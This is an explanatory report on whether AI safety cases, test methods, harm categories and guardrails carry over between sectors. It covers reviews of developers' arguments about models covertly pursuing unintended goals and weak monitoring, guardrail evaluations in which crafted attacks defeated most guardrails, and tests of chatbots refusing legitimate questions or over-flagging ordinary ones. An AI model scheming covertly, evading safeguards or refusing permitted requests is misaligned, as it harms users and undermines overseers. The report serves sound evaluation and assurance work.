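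In a later paper, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the same three researchers (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticise the safety cases that developers of the most advanced models have begun to write. They note that developers justify using safety cases by pointing to their success in nuclear power, aviation and similar industries. This justification fails if developers do not use the methods that produced that success.

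They consider work on safety throughout a system's life the most important of these methods. In their safety cases, developers mostly assess whether a finished model is safe to release, largely by testing it for dangerous behaviour. An aeroplane is safe to fly because of particular decisions engineers made during its development, not merely because it passed flight tests.

Feakins and colleagues also object to turning safety arguments into hard standards, because the method is meant to let companies make arguments that fit their own circumstances. They dislike splitting the case for a model into separate parts, such as one for its initial training, since decisions at one stage affect the others. These objections probably rule out a fixed set of claims that every sector must copy, but they leave room for a shared form that sets out what to consider.

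### What outside reviewers could confirm

Developers' safety arguments now look much like safety cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its argument about misalignment (models acting on aims that their developers did not intend) into eight numbered claims, some with subclaims. A later part lists limitations, including the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. Reviews of such documents in 2026 give some evidence of how this structure can help outside readers.

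*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports an attempt to apply established safety-case methods to Google DeepMind's published argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro. The top claim was that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing unintended goals. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They praised the clear claim, the thoughtful tests and the decision to publish them.

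Many of the reviewers' concerns were about context. They could not tell whether the company had used the argument to decide on release or meant it only as research. The argument did not define "severe harm", so they had to supply their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They did not know whether "the model" included its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A template can include a heading for each of these details, but the developer has to supply them.

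The reviewers also challenged Google DeepMind's premise that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Google DeepMind had inferred from this that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. The reviewers pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything.

This is fairly good evidence that the form helps outsiders find weak points, even in a field far from where it began. The reviewers also borrowed the car industry's three factors (severity, exposure and controllability) to judge how rigorous the argument should have been. They began with an unstructured reading, though, so they might have found some of the same concerns without the notation.

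In May, METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on whether models could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed that this risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of evidence that appeared later, including results from its own tests.

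In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed that section of the August report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, as Anthropic claimed. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

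In safety-case terms, the reviewers accepted the top claim but relied mostly on one branch of the argument, that the model's capabilities are limited. That branch weakens with each more capable model, so the conclusion may not hold for later ones. A reader who saw only "METR agrees that the risk is low" would miss this limitation.

The review was also relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version contained examples missing from the public one, which led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions.

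METR had much more access for two documents it published in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The reviewers and the developer could therefore agree on the top claim but disagree about whether the models had met a stated criterion.

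In the companion document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was to protect information that could help other developers advance faster. METR could say that evidence had been redacted and describe it in general terms. The public can therefore learn what METR concluded, but has to trust its judgement instead of checking the argument. A common format cannot solve this problem, which would also arise if a retailer or a maker of medical software treated its test data as a trade secret.

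### Evidence on whether safety cases work

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Royal Air Force's Nimrod fleet. In 2006 one of the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that work on the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for decades, and they missed the danger that caused the fire.

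Feakins and colleagues call this kind of failure "paper safety", meaning a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its writers already believe. Reusable templates could make it more common, since they reduce the effort of producing a plausible document without reducing the effort of finding hazards. A company proud of a popular chatbot has much the same incentive to assume it is safe. Habli and colleagues accept this risk and regard the habit of continual, open engagement with safety as the method's greatest strength, though a regulator can require a document far more easily than it can require that habit.

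In 2016, Mark Sujan and colleagues reviewed safety-case practice in six UK industries and asked whether healthcare providers should adopt it. They suggested that providers might do better to use safety cases to set out their risks than to prove to a regulator that their services were acceptably safe, partly because safety management was arguably less mature in healthcare than in the industries where the method had developed. A safety case can therefore serve different purposes in different sectors, which supports a common form but weakens the argument for giving a completed case the same regulatory weight everywhere.

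Their review compared practices and did not measure how many accidents safety cases prevented. Habli and colleagues, who include Sujan, acknowledge that critics have found no robust evidence that safety cases work as a regulatory approach, and that organisations adopt them because they seem sensible rather than because anyone has conclusively shown that they help. Their effect is hard to measure because industries often adopted safety cases after a disaster, when they were changing other rules too, and because major accidents are so rare that a before-and-after comparison provides little evidence.

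Testing whether an argument's structure transfers would take fewer resources than measuring accidents. Researchers could give several teams the same retail chatbot with known faults, and ask some to adapt a safety case template written for triage while others start from a blank page. Independent reviewers who know the faults would count how many each team missed, and reviewers who don't know them would judge which cases were convincing. If the template produced more convincing cases but found no more faults, the common structure would be harmful.

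## Do test results and harm categories carry over?

A safety case needs evidence, and producing new evidence for every setting is expensive. When a company that has tested a system for one customer sells it to another, it would like to reuse the test method, the list of harms, the filters that block those harms, or the scores. The more of these it can safely reuse, the stronger the argument for cross-sector standards and universal criteria.

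### Test methods

Singapore has tried similar testing techniques in ten industries. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), it paired 17 organisations that had deployed applications built on large language models with 16 specialist testing firms. The pilot had five ground rules:

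- The application had to use at least one language model or multimodal model (one that also handles images or sound).
- It had to be in use already, or intended for use.
- The tests had to be technical, rather than checks on whether the organisation followed a process.
- The tests had to cover the whole application and not just the model inside it.
- The tester had to come from a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application.

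Because the pilot excluded process checks, it provides evidence about test methods but very little about the rest of a common procedure.

The testers used a small number of techniques. They used fixed sets of questions, red teaming and simulations of rare cases, and had experts, simple rules or another language model judge the answers. The harms they looked for and the measures they chose varied much more than the techniques did.

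| Application | A risk that mattered to the deployer | How the tester measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of bowel examinations, Changi General Hospital | Wrong facts or wrong follow-up advice | Compare the facts and advice with experts' answers |
| Candidate screening, MIND Interview | Unfair bias | Compare outcomes by sex, by race, and by both together |
| Draft emails to wealth management clients, Standard Chartered | Inaccurate or inconsistent drafts | Count invented and contradictory statements; compare repeated drafts |
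| Airport assistant, Changi Airport | Refusal of legitimate questions | Find the share of refused questions that the assistant should have answered |

Only five of the 17 projects used standard benchmarks, mostly for general risks such as toxic content and poor security. Testers avoided these benchmarks when they had to check answers against an organisation's own documents. Thirteen projects had difficulty finding or generating suitable test data.

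The hospital's application extracts eight key facts, such as the number and size of polyps, from colonoscopy and tissue sample reports, and recommends follow-up under American guidelines. The hospital had been scoring the application's summaries with a popular open-source metric. Such a metric may give every claim in the source equal weight, but a summary with the wrong number of polyps may be useless even if the rest is good.

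*Medical Report Summarisation* (AI Verify Foundation, 2025) describes how the testing firm, SoftServe, kept this score for comparison and added more detailed checks. SoftServe compared each extracted fact and the final recommendation with an expert's answers. It also wrote the guidelines as a short program to check whether the application's advice followed from the facts it had extracted. Some recommendations were right even though a fact was wrong, so testing the recommendations alone would have missed those errors. This may have happened because several criteria can lead to the same advice.

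Another hospital, or an insurer that applies written rules to claims, could reuse this design, but it would have to replace the rules, the list of facts and the experts' answers, which is most of the work. SoftServe used about 100 reports, a sample small enough that even a perfect result would not let the hospital rule out a true error rate of about 3%.

Metrics with the same name can also measure different things. Testers often score "faithfulness", the extent to which an answer agrees with its source. Suppose a shop's policy allows refunds within 21 days and its chatbot adds that this includes gifts, which the policy does not mention. The answer passes if faithfulness only requires that nothing contradict the source, but fails if the source must support every statement. Two sectors could therefore both use a metric called faithfulness but run different tests.

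According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, participants in the pilot wanted standards that would remove such differences, so that two testers would reach the same outcome on the same system. The pilot doesn't show how much testers' results differ now, because nearly every application had only one tester. The organisers also did not ask to see the test results. The pilot is therefore good evidence of what practitioners thought worth testing in each setting, but not of whether their tests found the important faults.

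### Harm categories

IMDA used the lessons of the pilot to write voluntary guidelines. The 2025 draft covered four common risks: hallucination (confidently stated falsehoods), undesirable content, data disclosure, and vulnerability to adversarial attack (prompts that try to override an application's safety measures). Version 1.0, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), added bias in decision-making.

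Testers have found the original four headings usable for very different products. The firm AIDX applied them to an emotional-support chatbot in Singapore, according to *Chatbot for Children and Youths*. Dynamo AI, another testing firm, applied them to a customer service chatbot from the Malaysian company Fourtitude. But the headings may not be sufficient, because a child's growing emotional dependence on a chatbot does not obviously fit under any of them.

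AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance* reports that Fourtitude and Dynamo AI had to add categories for religious, royal, political and racial sensitivities. In an earlier test of Fourtitude's chatbot, described in the foundation's *Assure.ai Customer Service Chatbot* (2025), the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers depended on cultural norms and legal precedents in the country of operation. This is a problem for sector profiles as well as universal criteria. A customer service profile written in Europe would fit the industry but not specify which answers about royalty are unacceptable in Malaysia.

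IMDA responds to this by standardising less as the criteria become more specific. It gives all five risks common definitions. For undesirable content, it lists separate benchmarks for Western countries, Singapore and South-East Asia, some of which are still in development. It recommends no common benchmark for bias or data leakage, because what counts as fair or confidential depends on the application.

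IMDA also rejects a universal baseline. Each organisation sets its own thresholds, preferably before testing, so that it cannot move them to suit the results. There are a few exceptions, which IMDA calls "hard-gates". An application should not produce child abuse material or terrorist content in response to any test prompt. IMDA accepts that an application that meets this standard may still produce such content in response to an untested prompt.

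Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has a default threshold of 95% safe responses to its 1,600 prompts. An application could pass with 80 unsafe answers, but a single failure on a high-stakes subject, such as harmful specialised advice, requires investigation. Agencies can adjust the threshold. Singapore thus combines common categories and a few common limits with thresholds that organisations choose. Regulators may impose stricter limits, but the scheme does not depend on sector bodies to write criteria.

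Finance is a useful test of common harm categories because the industry has its own detailed rules. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared existing lists of AI harms with the laws and duties that apply to investment and capital markets. Nearly all of the researchers worked at Bloomberg, which sells data and software to that industry.

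They started with three kinds of organisation: firms that invest money, firms that arrange trades, and companies that supply technology to both. They then traced the risks to handling information, communicating with clients, and making or supporting investments, which produced 14 categories. Some, such as discrimination, offensive language, and disclosure of personal data, would suit almost any business. Others, such as market abuse, leaks of non-public information, and advice on what to buy or sell, are specific to finance. Two further categories allow for the rules of a particular country or product.

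General harm categories can be too lenient for this sector. A widely used benchmark from the industry group MLCommons accepts specialised advice if the model adds a disclaimer. A disclaimer may not satisfy the rules for brokers, whose recommendations must suit the client and have a reasonable basis. General categories can also be too strict. An investor may have a good reason to ask whether a company has used child labour, but a filter built for the public might treat the question as harmful.

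Gehrmann and colleagues point out that "discrimination" and "personal data" also mean different things in different frameworks. A regulator who compares only the headings of reports from two sectors could easily and mistakenly assume that the testers had counted the same thing.

### Safeguards

A guardrail is a program that flags harmful content in what a user asks an AI system or in what the system answers. Companies would save a lot of work if they could buy one guardrail and use it everywhere. Gehrmann and colleagues tested whether general-purpose guardrails could recognise the harms on their list for finance.

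Examples came from four red-teaming events, where participants with backgrounds in finance, AI engineering and security, all trained on the list of harms, tried to make several financial question-answering systems misbehave. At least three trained annotators labelled most of the examples, and their majority vote decided the label. The data contained 10,400 inputs, of which 5,898 were harmful, and 7,340 outputs, of which 772 were harmful. Experts also wrote 649 ordinary business questions that no guardrail should flag.

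Gehrmann and colleagues tested four guardrails: two versions of Meta's Llama Guard, NVIDIA's AEGIS and Google's ShieldGemma. They ran each with its standard instructions, then with instructions that added the financial categories.

| Guardrail | Harmful inputs caught, standard instructions | Harmful inputs caught, financial categories added | Ordinary questions flagged, standard instructions | Ordinary questions flagged, financial categories added |
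|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 23% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% | 22% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 35% | 0% | 32.8% |

With standard instructions, the best guardrail caught fewer than a quarter of the harmful inputs. The guardrails did worse on the systems' answers, catching between 1% and 12% of harmful outputs. Adding the financial categories improved ShieldGemma most. It then caught 73% of the requests for financial transactions or advice, up from none, but it also flagged about a third of the ordinary questions, too many for most companies to keep using it.

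The low scores on financial harms are not very surprising, since the developers had not built the guardrails to find them. The results on harms that the guardrails were supposed to cover are more troubling. One of the 14 categories covers violence, weapons, self-harm and similar subjects, which most general lists include. F1 scores combine how many harms a guardrail finds with how often its warnings are right, and a perfect score is 1. On their own test sets, the developers had reported F1 scores of 0.94 for Llama Guard 3, 0.83 for ShieldGemma and 0.76 for AEGIS. On this category in the financial data, the scores were 0.34, 0.55 and 0.58 respectively, which put Llama Guard 3 last instead of first.

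Some of this drop may come from differences in how the researchers defined the category and scored the answers. Gehrmann and colleagues accept that definitions vary but think this explains only a small part of the drop. Red-teamers also try to produce difficult examples, so the guardrails might catch a larger share of the harmful questions that ordinary users ask.

Existing safeguards may not be able to enforce a new sector profile, even if its criteria are good. The experiment added the financial categories to the guardrails' instructions, which is roughly what a company would do if it received a new profile and bought no new software. In 2025 this mostly failed, probably because the guardrails' training had already determined what they could recognise.

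*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, tested 19 guardrails in eight domains. It extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents, including platform rules, professional guidance and laws. For each rule, language models wrote examples that broke it and similar examples that complied with it, more than 100,000 in total. The F1 scores below, on a scale of 0 to 100, are for five of the guardrails. The social media column covers messaging and posting platforms, and the human resources column covers service and infrastructure companies.

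| Guardrail | Social media | Human resources | Finance | Education | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 71 | 80 | 90 | 80 | 64 | 85 |
| WildGuard | 76 | 77 | 87 | 69 | 55 | 80 |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 62 | 36 | 59 | 34 | 39 | 84 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 39 | 31 | 2 | 18 | 25 | 51 |
| Azure Content Safety | 20 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard 4 had almost the same scores in cybersecurity, but Granite Guardian did more than twice as well in human resources. Its scores were reasonably good in all six domains. So a safeguard can work across sectors, but a good score in one sector is weak evidence that it will work in others.

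Results were more consistent within a domain. Guardrails that did well on messaging platforms also tended to do well on streaming services, which gives some support for organising tests by sector. But scores varied widely between harms, and a single score for social media would hide this variation. On Instagram's rules, guardrails averaged 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for misrepresentation of identity.

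Tests for the financial sector can also differ in what they cover. Both studies tested AEGIS and ShieldGemma. AEGIS caught 32% of the harmful financial examples in Poly-Guard and 17% of the harmful inputs in the Bloomberg data, while ShieldGemma caught 1% and 10%, respectively. Poly-Guard's financial rules cover matters such as fraud, insider trading and money laundering. Bloomberg's data also contain requests for investment advice, attempts to extract confidential information and questions unrelated to finance. Two companies in the same industry could reasonably need different tests.

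Poly-Guard is limited because its rules come mostly from Western institutions and global platforms, it has no healthcare domain, and language models wrote its examples. Kang and colleagues found that carefully worded attacks could defeat most leading guardrails. On average, 93% of attacks succeeded against a larger version of Granite Guardian, but only 20% against WildGuard. The best guardrail for ordinary use may therefore be a poor choice where users have a reason to evade it.

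Both studies tested guardrails from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current products perform. Newer models may be better at following a sector's written criteria, but new versions do not improve evenly. Across four versions of LlamaGuard, the average score on Instagram's rules rose from 0.294 to 0.605, while the score for hate speech fell slightly between the third version and the fourth. A company that updates its guardrail would have to repeat its tests even if it stayed in the same sector.

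### Scores moved between hospitals

Hospitals have long used prediction models that somebody else developed and tested. The best-known cautionary case, now several years old, is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic patient records, offered the model, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

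*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert threshold examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

The model had stayed within one sector and was doing the task its developers had built it for. A later study by Patrick Lyons and colleagues (2023) found that its AUC ranged from about 0.55 to 0.73 across nine hospitals in one network. A sector profile could require every hospital to use the AUC and meet a minimum value, but a hospital could not tell from the supplier's score whether it met that minimum. STAT, a medical news outlet, reported in 2022 that Epic had revised the model and now recommended training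 it on a hospital's own data before use.

Local validation means testing a model on the patients, records and working practices of the place that will use it. Many hospitals skip it. Paige Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed a national survey and found that about 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated a model's accuracy on data from their own health system and 44% had evaluated it for bias. Hospitals with better finances were more likely to run these evaluations. Requiring local validation everywhere would therefore be hardest on the poorest hospitals, unless suppliers or regulators helped them.

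The share of a model's warnings that are correct depends on how common the condition is, as with a triage tool's alarms. This is one reason for local validation. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients. One patient in ten has the condition at the first hospital, and one in a hundred at the second.

| | One patient in ten | One patient in a hundred |
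|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 10 |
| Correct alarms (80% of them) | 80 | 8 |
| False alarms (10% of the other patients) | 90 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 80 of 170, or 47% | 8 of 107, or about 7% |

If *p* is the share of patients who have the condition, the general formula is:

share of alarms that are correct = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

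The model makes errors at the same rates in both hospitals, but nurses at the second one would see about 12 false alarms for every correct one. For 47% of alarms to be correct there, as at the first hospital, the model would need a specificity of about 99.1% without missing more patients.

If only the frequency of the condition changed, an evaluator could correct for it with the formula without retesting the model. Usually other things change too. A hospital may see milder cases, order blood tests at a different stage or define the condition differently, and any of these can alter the sensitivity and specificity. Evaluators can use the formula to rule out a bad purchase early, but they still need local data.

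Guardrails have the same problem in a more extreme form, because harmful requests are rare. Gehrmann and colleagues give the example of a guardrail that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary questions in a system where one question in 10,000 is malicious. Even if it caught every malicious question, it would block about 100 ordinary questions for each malicious one.

A guardrail's warnings can be correct far less often in a company's everyday use than in red-team tests, where many more of the examples are harmful. With standard instructions, 91% of Llama Guard 3's warnings about inputs in the Bloomberg data were correct. If one real question in 1,000 were harmful and the guardrail's error rates stayed the same, only about a tenth of its warnings would be correct. This estimate is rough because so few of the 649 ordinary questions in the data triggered a warning.

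### Results belong to a configuration

Even in one setting, a test result may apply to only one version of a product. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, a test for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good covered seven chatbots' answers to questions about voting logistics. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that 14% of the answers collected in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for OpenAI's ChatGPT.

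Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which lets programmers send questions to the model without going through the website or app. The non-profit said it got comparable results on the web interface. If so, the access route probably explains little of Claude's error rate. But the disagreement arose because the result was labelled "Claude", with no indication of which configuration the testers had used.

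Each configuration could matter to some users. A voter who uses the app needs to know how the app performs. A county election office that builds its own chatbot through the developer interface might not get the app's safeguards, so results from that interface would be more relevant to the office. The office would still have to test its chatbot with its own instructions and sources.

Companies also change their products while researchers are testing them. CyberScoop reported that in February 2026, between the first and second rounds of a study, Google AI stopped giving written summaries in response to election questions in incognito mode and supplied only links. Any comparison of the two rounds would have been between two different products. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced a partnership to show American users details such as voting locations when they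 ask ChatGPT about them. A tester who used only OpenAI's developer interface would probably not see this feature.

Studies of voting information also differ in what they count as a good answer. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) assessed six models against four metrics, one of which covered whether answers were clear, complete and up to date. States United's *AI and Elections* found that ChatGPT and Google AI gave incomplete and inconsistent answers even as their accuracy improved. An answer that gives the right registration deadline but omits the identification a voter must bring could pass an accuracy test but fail a completeness test. American election rules also vary by state and often by county, so a national average may not help a voter in one county much.

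To make a result reusable, a tester has to record the model version, the access route, the active safeguards, any search tools, the date and the definition of a correct answer. A cross-sector standard could reasonably require this record, since the list hardly depends on the industry. The record would let the next user see what had changed, though it would not make an old result valid for a new configuration.

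### Measuring robustness in context

NIST, which published the American risk management framework, has tried to measure how well applications perform in realistic use. Its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), launched in 2024, examines an application in three ways. In model testing, evaluators check whether it can do what its developers intend. In red teaming, they try to make it break its rules, and in field testing, they observe people using it under more ordinary conditions.

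The first pilot used three low-stakes tasks as stand-ins for more serious problems. One application had to discuss television series without revealing the plot, another had to plan meals for people with particular dietary needs, and a third had to give accurate information about travel and places. An application that reveals plot twists may also have trouble protecting confidential business information, but that would need to be tested.

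NIST combines the results in a Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which arranges measurements in a tree. The lowest level contains individual measurements, such as an annotator's judgement of a conversation or a user's answers to a questionnaire. Each branching point combines the values below it by a stated rule, and the top one gives the overall score. A reader can trace a poor score back down the tree to see whether the problem arose in red teaming or in ordinary use.

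Different sectors could share the tree and the three kinds of testing, but sharing the rules that combine the scores would be harder. Suppose an application scores 0.9 in model testing, 0.9 in field testing and 0.3 in red teaming, where higher is better. The average is 0.7 and the minimum is 0.3. The average may be adequate for an application that recommends television series, but a hospital or bank would probably want to use the minimum.

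## Do common documentation and review find problems and reduce harm?

Evaluators often cannot reuse scores and thresholds in a new setting, so the case for a common layer depends heavily on procedure. For that case to hold, very different organisations must be able to carry out the same steps, and doing so must reduce harm to people. An inspector can check the first condition by looking for documents, but testing the second requires comparing organisations that followed the procedure with those that did not. Such comparisons are rare for AI, so the best evidence comes from factories, slaughterhouses and hospitals.

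### One assurance framework in two organisations

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) introduces a procedure that outside assessors could use on AI systems in any organisation. The procedure covers six groups of people, from leaders to affected communities, and seven stages in a system's life, from deciding what it is for to monitoring it in use. It includes a matrix showing how involved each group should be at each stage, an interview guide for each group, and a template for the final report.

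In the remaining part, a maturity matrix, assessors use the interviews and documents to grade both the process and its outcome on each topic, on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". For example, when they assess whether the system suits the way an organisation works, the process is lagging if the team never considered how staff do the task today, and the outcome is lagging if the existing method is better than the AI system in every relevant respect. All topics have equal weight, which makes the matrix easy to use anywhere but implies a judgement about how much each topic matters to harm. A hospital might reasonably want poor monitoring to count for more than a poor fit with existing routines.

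Two of the researchers tried the framework on two real systems. The first was a tool for labelling business documents at a large private company, which had already abandoned it. The researchers interviewed four employees and learned that business leaders had pushed for the project to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. The team had not consulted the intended users properly, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for".

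The second was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. The agency was still testing it. The researchers interviewed seven people. One end user wanted concrete information about the tool's effects but had no way to get it. Three successive teams had worked on the project, and staff turnover had left gaps in what people knew about earlier decisions.

The same procedure found plausible problems in a company and a public agency, but the test was very small. The researchers used the first set of interviews to help write the maturity matrix, so only the housing case was a partly independent test. They collected no data on model performance or other outcomes, so half of the framework went largely untested. They also interviewed nobody who needed housing, and one end user doubted that such people would understand the questions. Without a comparison group, it is unclear whether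 the framework found more than an experienced consultant would have.

Six experts from finance, the car industry and a non-profit watched a ten-minute presentation of the framework and generally thought it comprehensive and usable, but one repeatedly called it too high-level and another thought it less applicable to general-purpose AI. One could not imagine any of their past employers submitting to third-party assurance. Three suggested that companies would be more willing to take part if the process were specific to their domain, which is a practical argument for sector regimes. Kim and colleagues describe their evidence as exploratory, make no causal claim, and say a proper test would be a randomised study over several years.

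Research comparing impact-assessment procedures also supports a common outline more than a common method. *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI* (Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab, 2024) cites a review of 38 methods for AI that found little coherence among them. Some analysed data in detail while others concentrated on consulting people, and some required publication while others served internal compliance. Skoric and colleagues conclude that no single method fits every context, but they still want a process template because developers might otherwise put their own interests first.

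The criteria fall under five headings: the norms behind the assessment, the rules of the process, the method, the engagement of affected people, and oversight. They come from a review of literature on privacy, health, environmental and human rights assessments, not from a trial. One of the reviewed frameworks, for privacy assessments, scores the quality of the report separately from whether the assessment achieved its aims, and the two scores could easily differ.

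### One list for every federal agency

The US government has run a much larger test of whether different organisations can follow one procedure. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, issued a memorandum known as M-25-21. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires seven minimum practices for "high-impact" AI:

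- test the system before use, in ways that reflect expected real-world outcomes
- complete an impact assessment
- monitor performance and possible harm
- train the people who operate the system
- provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- offer affected people a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback

In the impact assessment, the agency must compare the AI with its existing process and explain why the data suit the purpose. An agency reviewer who had no part in development must look for gaps, and a named official must sign to accept the remaining risk. OMB sets no tolerable error rates. The arrangement is therefore close to the layered model, with agencies in place of sectors.

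The list applies only if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on matters such as health, civil rights, or access to housing or employment. A system can meet this test even when a human is involved. Agencies can exempt small, temporary pilots. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system after a written risk assessment, if meeting the requirement would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify each year that it remains valid, and the agency must normally publish a summary.

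Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the practices or safely stop using the AI. The memorandum still applied that autumn, when a Treasury inspector was measuring the tax service, the IRS, against it. The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies about the deadline. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports a wide range of results, including these:

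| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Reported full compliance; listed one high-impact use |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring protocols and no completed independent review |
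| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information about an appeal process for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact; had not met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Posted no updated inventory and did not respond |

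The deadline seems to have prompted some agencies to review the AI systems they were using. But most of these entries are self-reported, and inspectors who asked for the documents found larger gaps.

The Agriculture Department's inspector general sampled eight potentially high-impact AI uses. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) found that the department had not carried out or documented the reviews required to classify them, and had not put the minimum practices in place by the deadline. The department also relied on staff to report their own AI uses, so the inspector general could not verify that the department's inventory of 82 operational uses was complete.

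Bracken (2026) reports in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* that four of five AI use cases at the IRS had no documentation of testing. Managers said that staff had checked the data but had not prioritised documenting or standardising the checks. Missing documentation therefore does not prove that staff skipped the work, but it does prevent a reviewer from judging how well they did it. The IRS promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November, seven months after the deadline.

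### Who decides that a system is high-impact

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had completed its forms, but its inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found a problem that the forms could not show. Clinicians were using two general-purpose chatbots for tasks such as drafting notes and summarising care, but the VA had not classed either as high-impact. It had given that label to a "scribe" tool that performs a similar task, and the label triggered requirements for testing and human oversight. Of 135 chatbot prompts that staff had shared with one another, 79 were clinical.

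VA leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and emphasised the responsibility of individual users, but the VA accepted the recommendation to evaluate the chatbots as high-impact. The report shows that two tools can do much the same work in the same organisation and be subject to very different procedures. It does not show that the VA broke the rule, because the inspector finished gathering evidence in February, before the deadline.

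The VA classed most of its AI uses as high-impact, 215 of the 367 in its 2025 inventory, according to Nextgov's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026). Some agencies list one such use or none. Part of this difference must come from the work the agencies do, since the VA runs hospitals. But an outsider who sees only the totals cannot tell how much comes from that work and how much from the way each agency interprets "principal basis".

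That interpretation was still changing in August 2026. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the stricter category (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). A score that is officially one of several inputs could still decide most cases if recruiters rarely consider the others, and someone would have to observe the recruiters to find out.

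Agencies have had little need for waivers. FedScoop found one in use, at the Energy Department, which had waived independent review for a document-search tool. The department had not classed the tool as high-impact, so it didn't need a waiver. Waivers may become more important. In October, Homeland Security adopted a policy that lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the department's directive, including its list of prohibited uses (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*).

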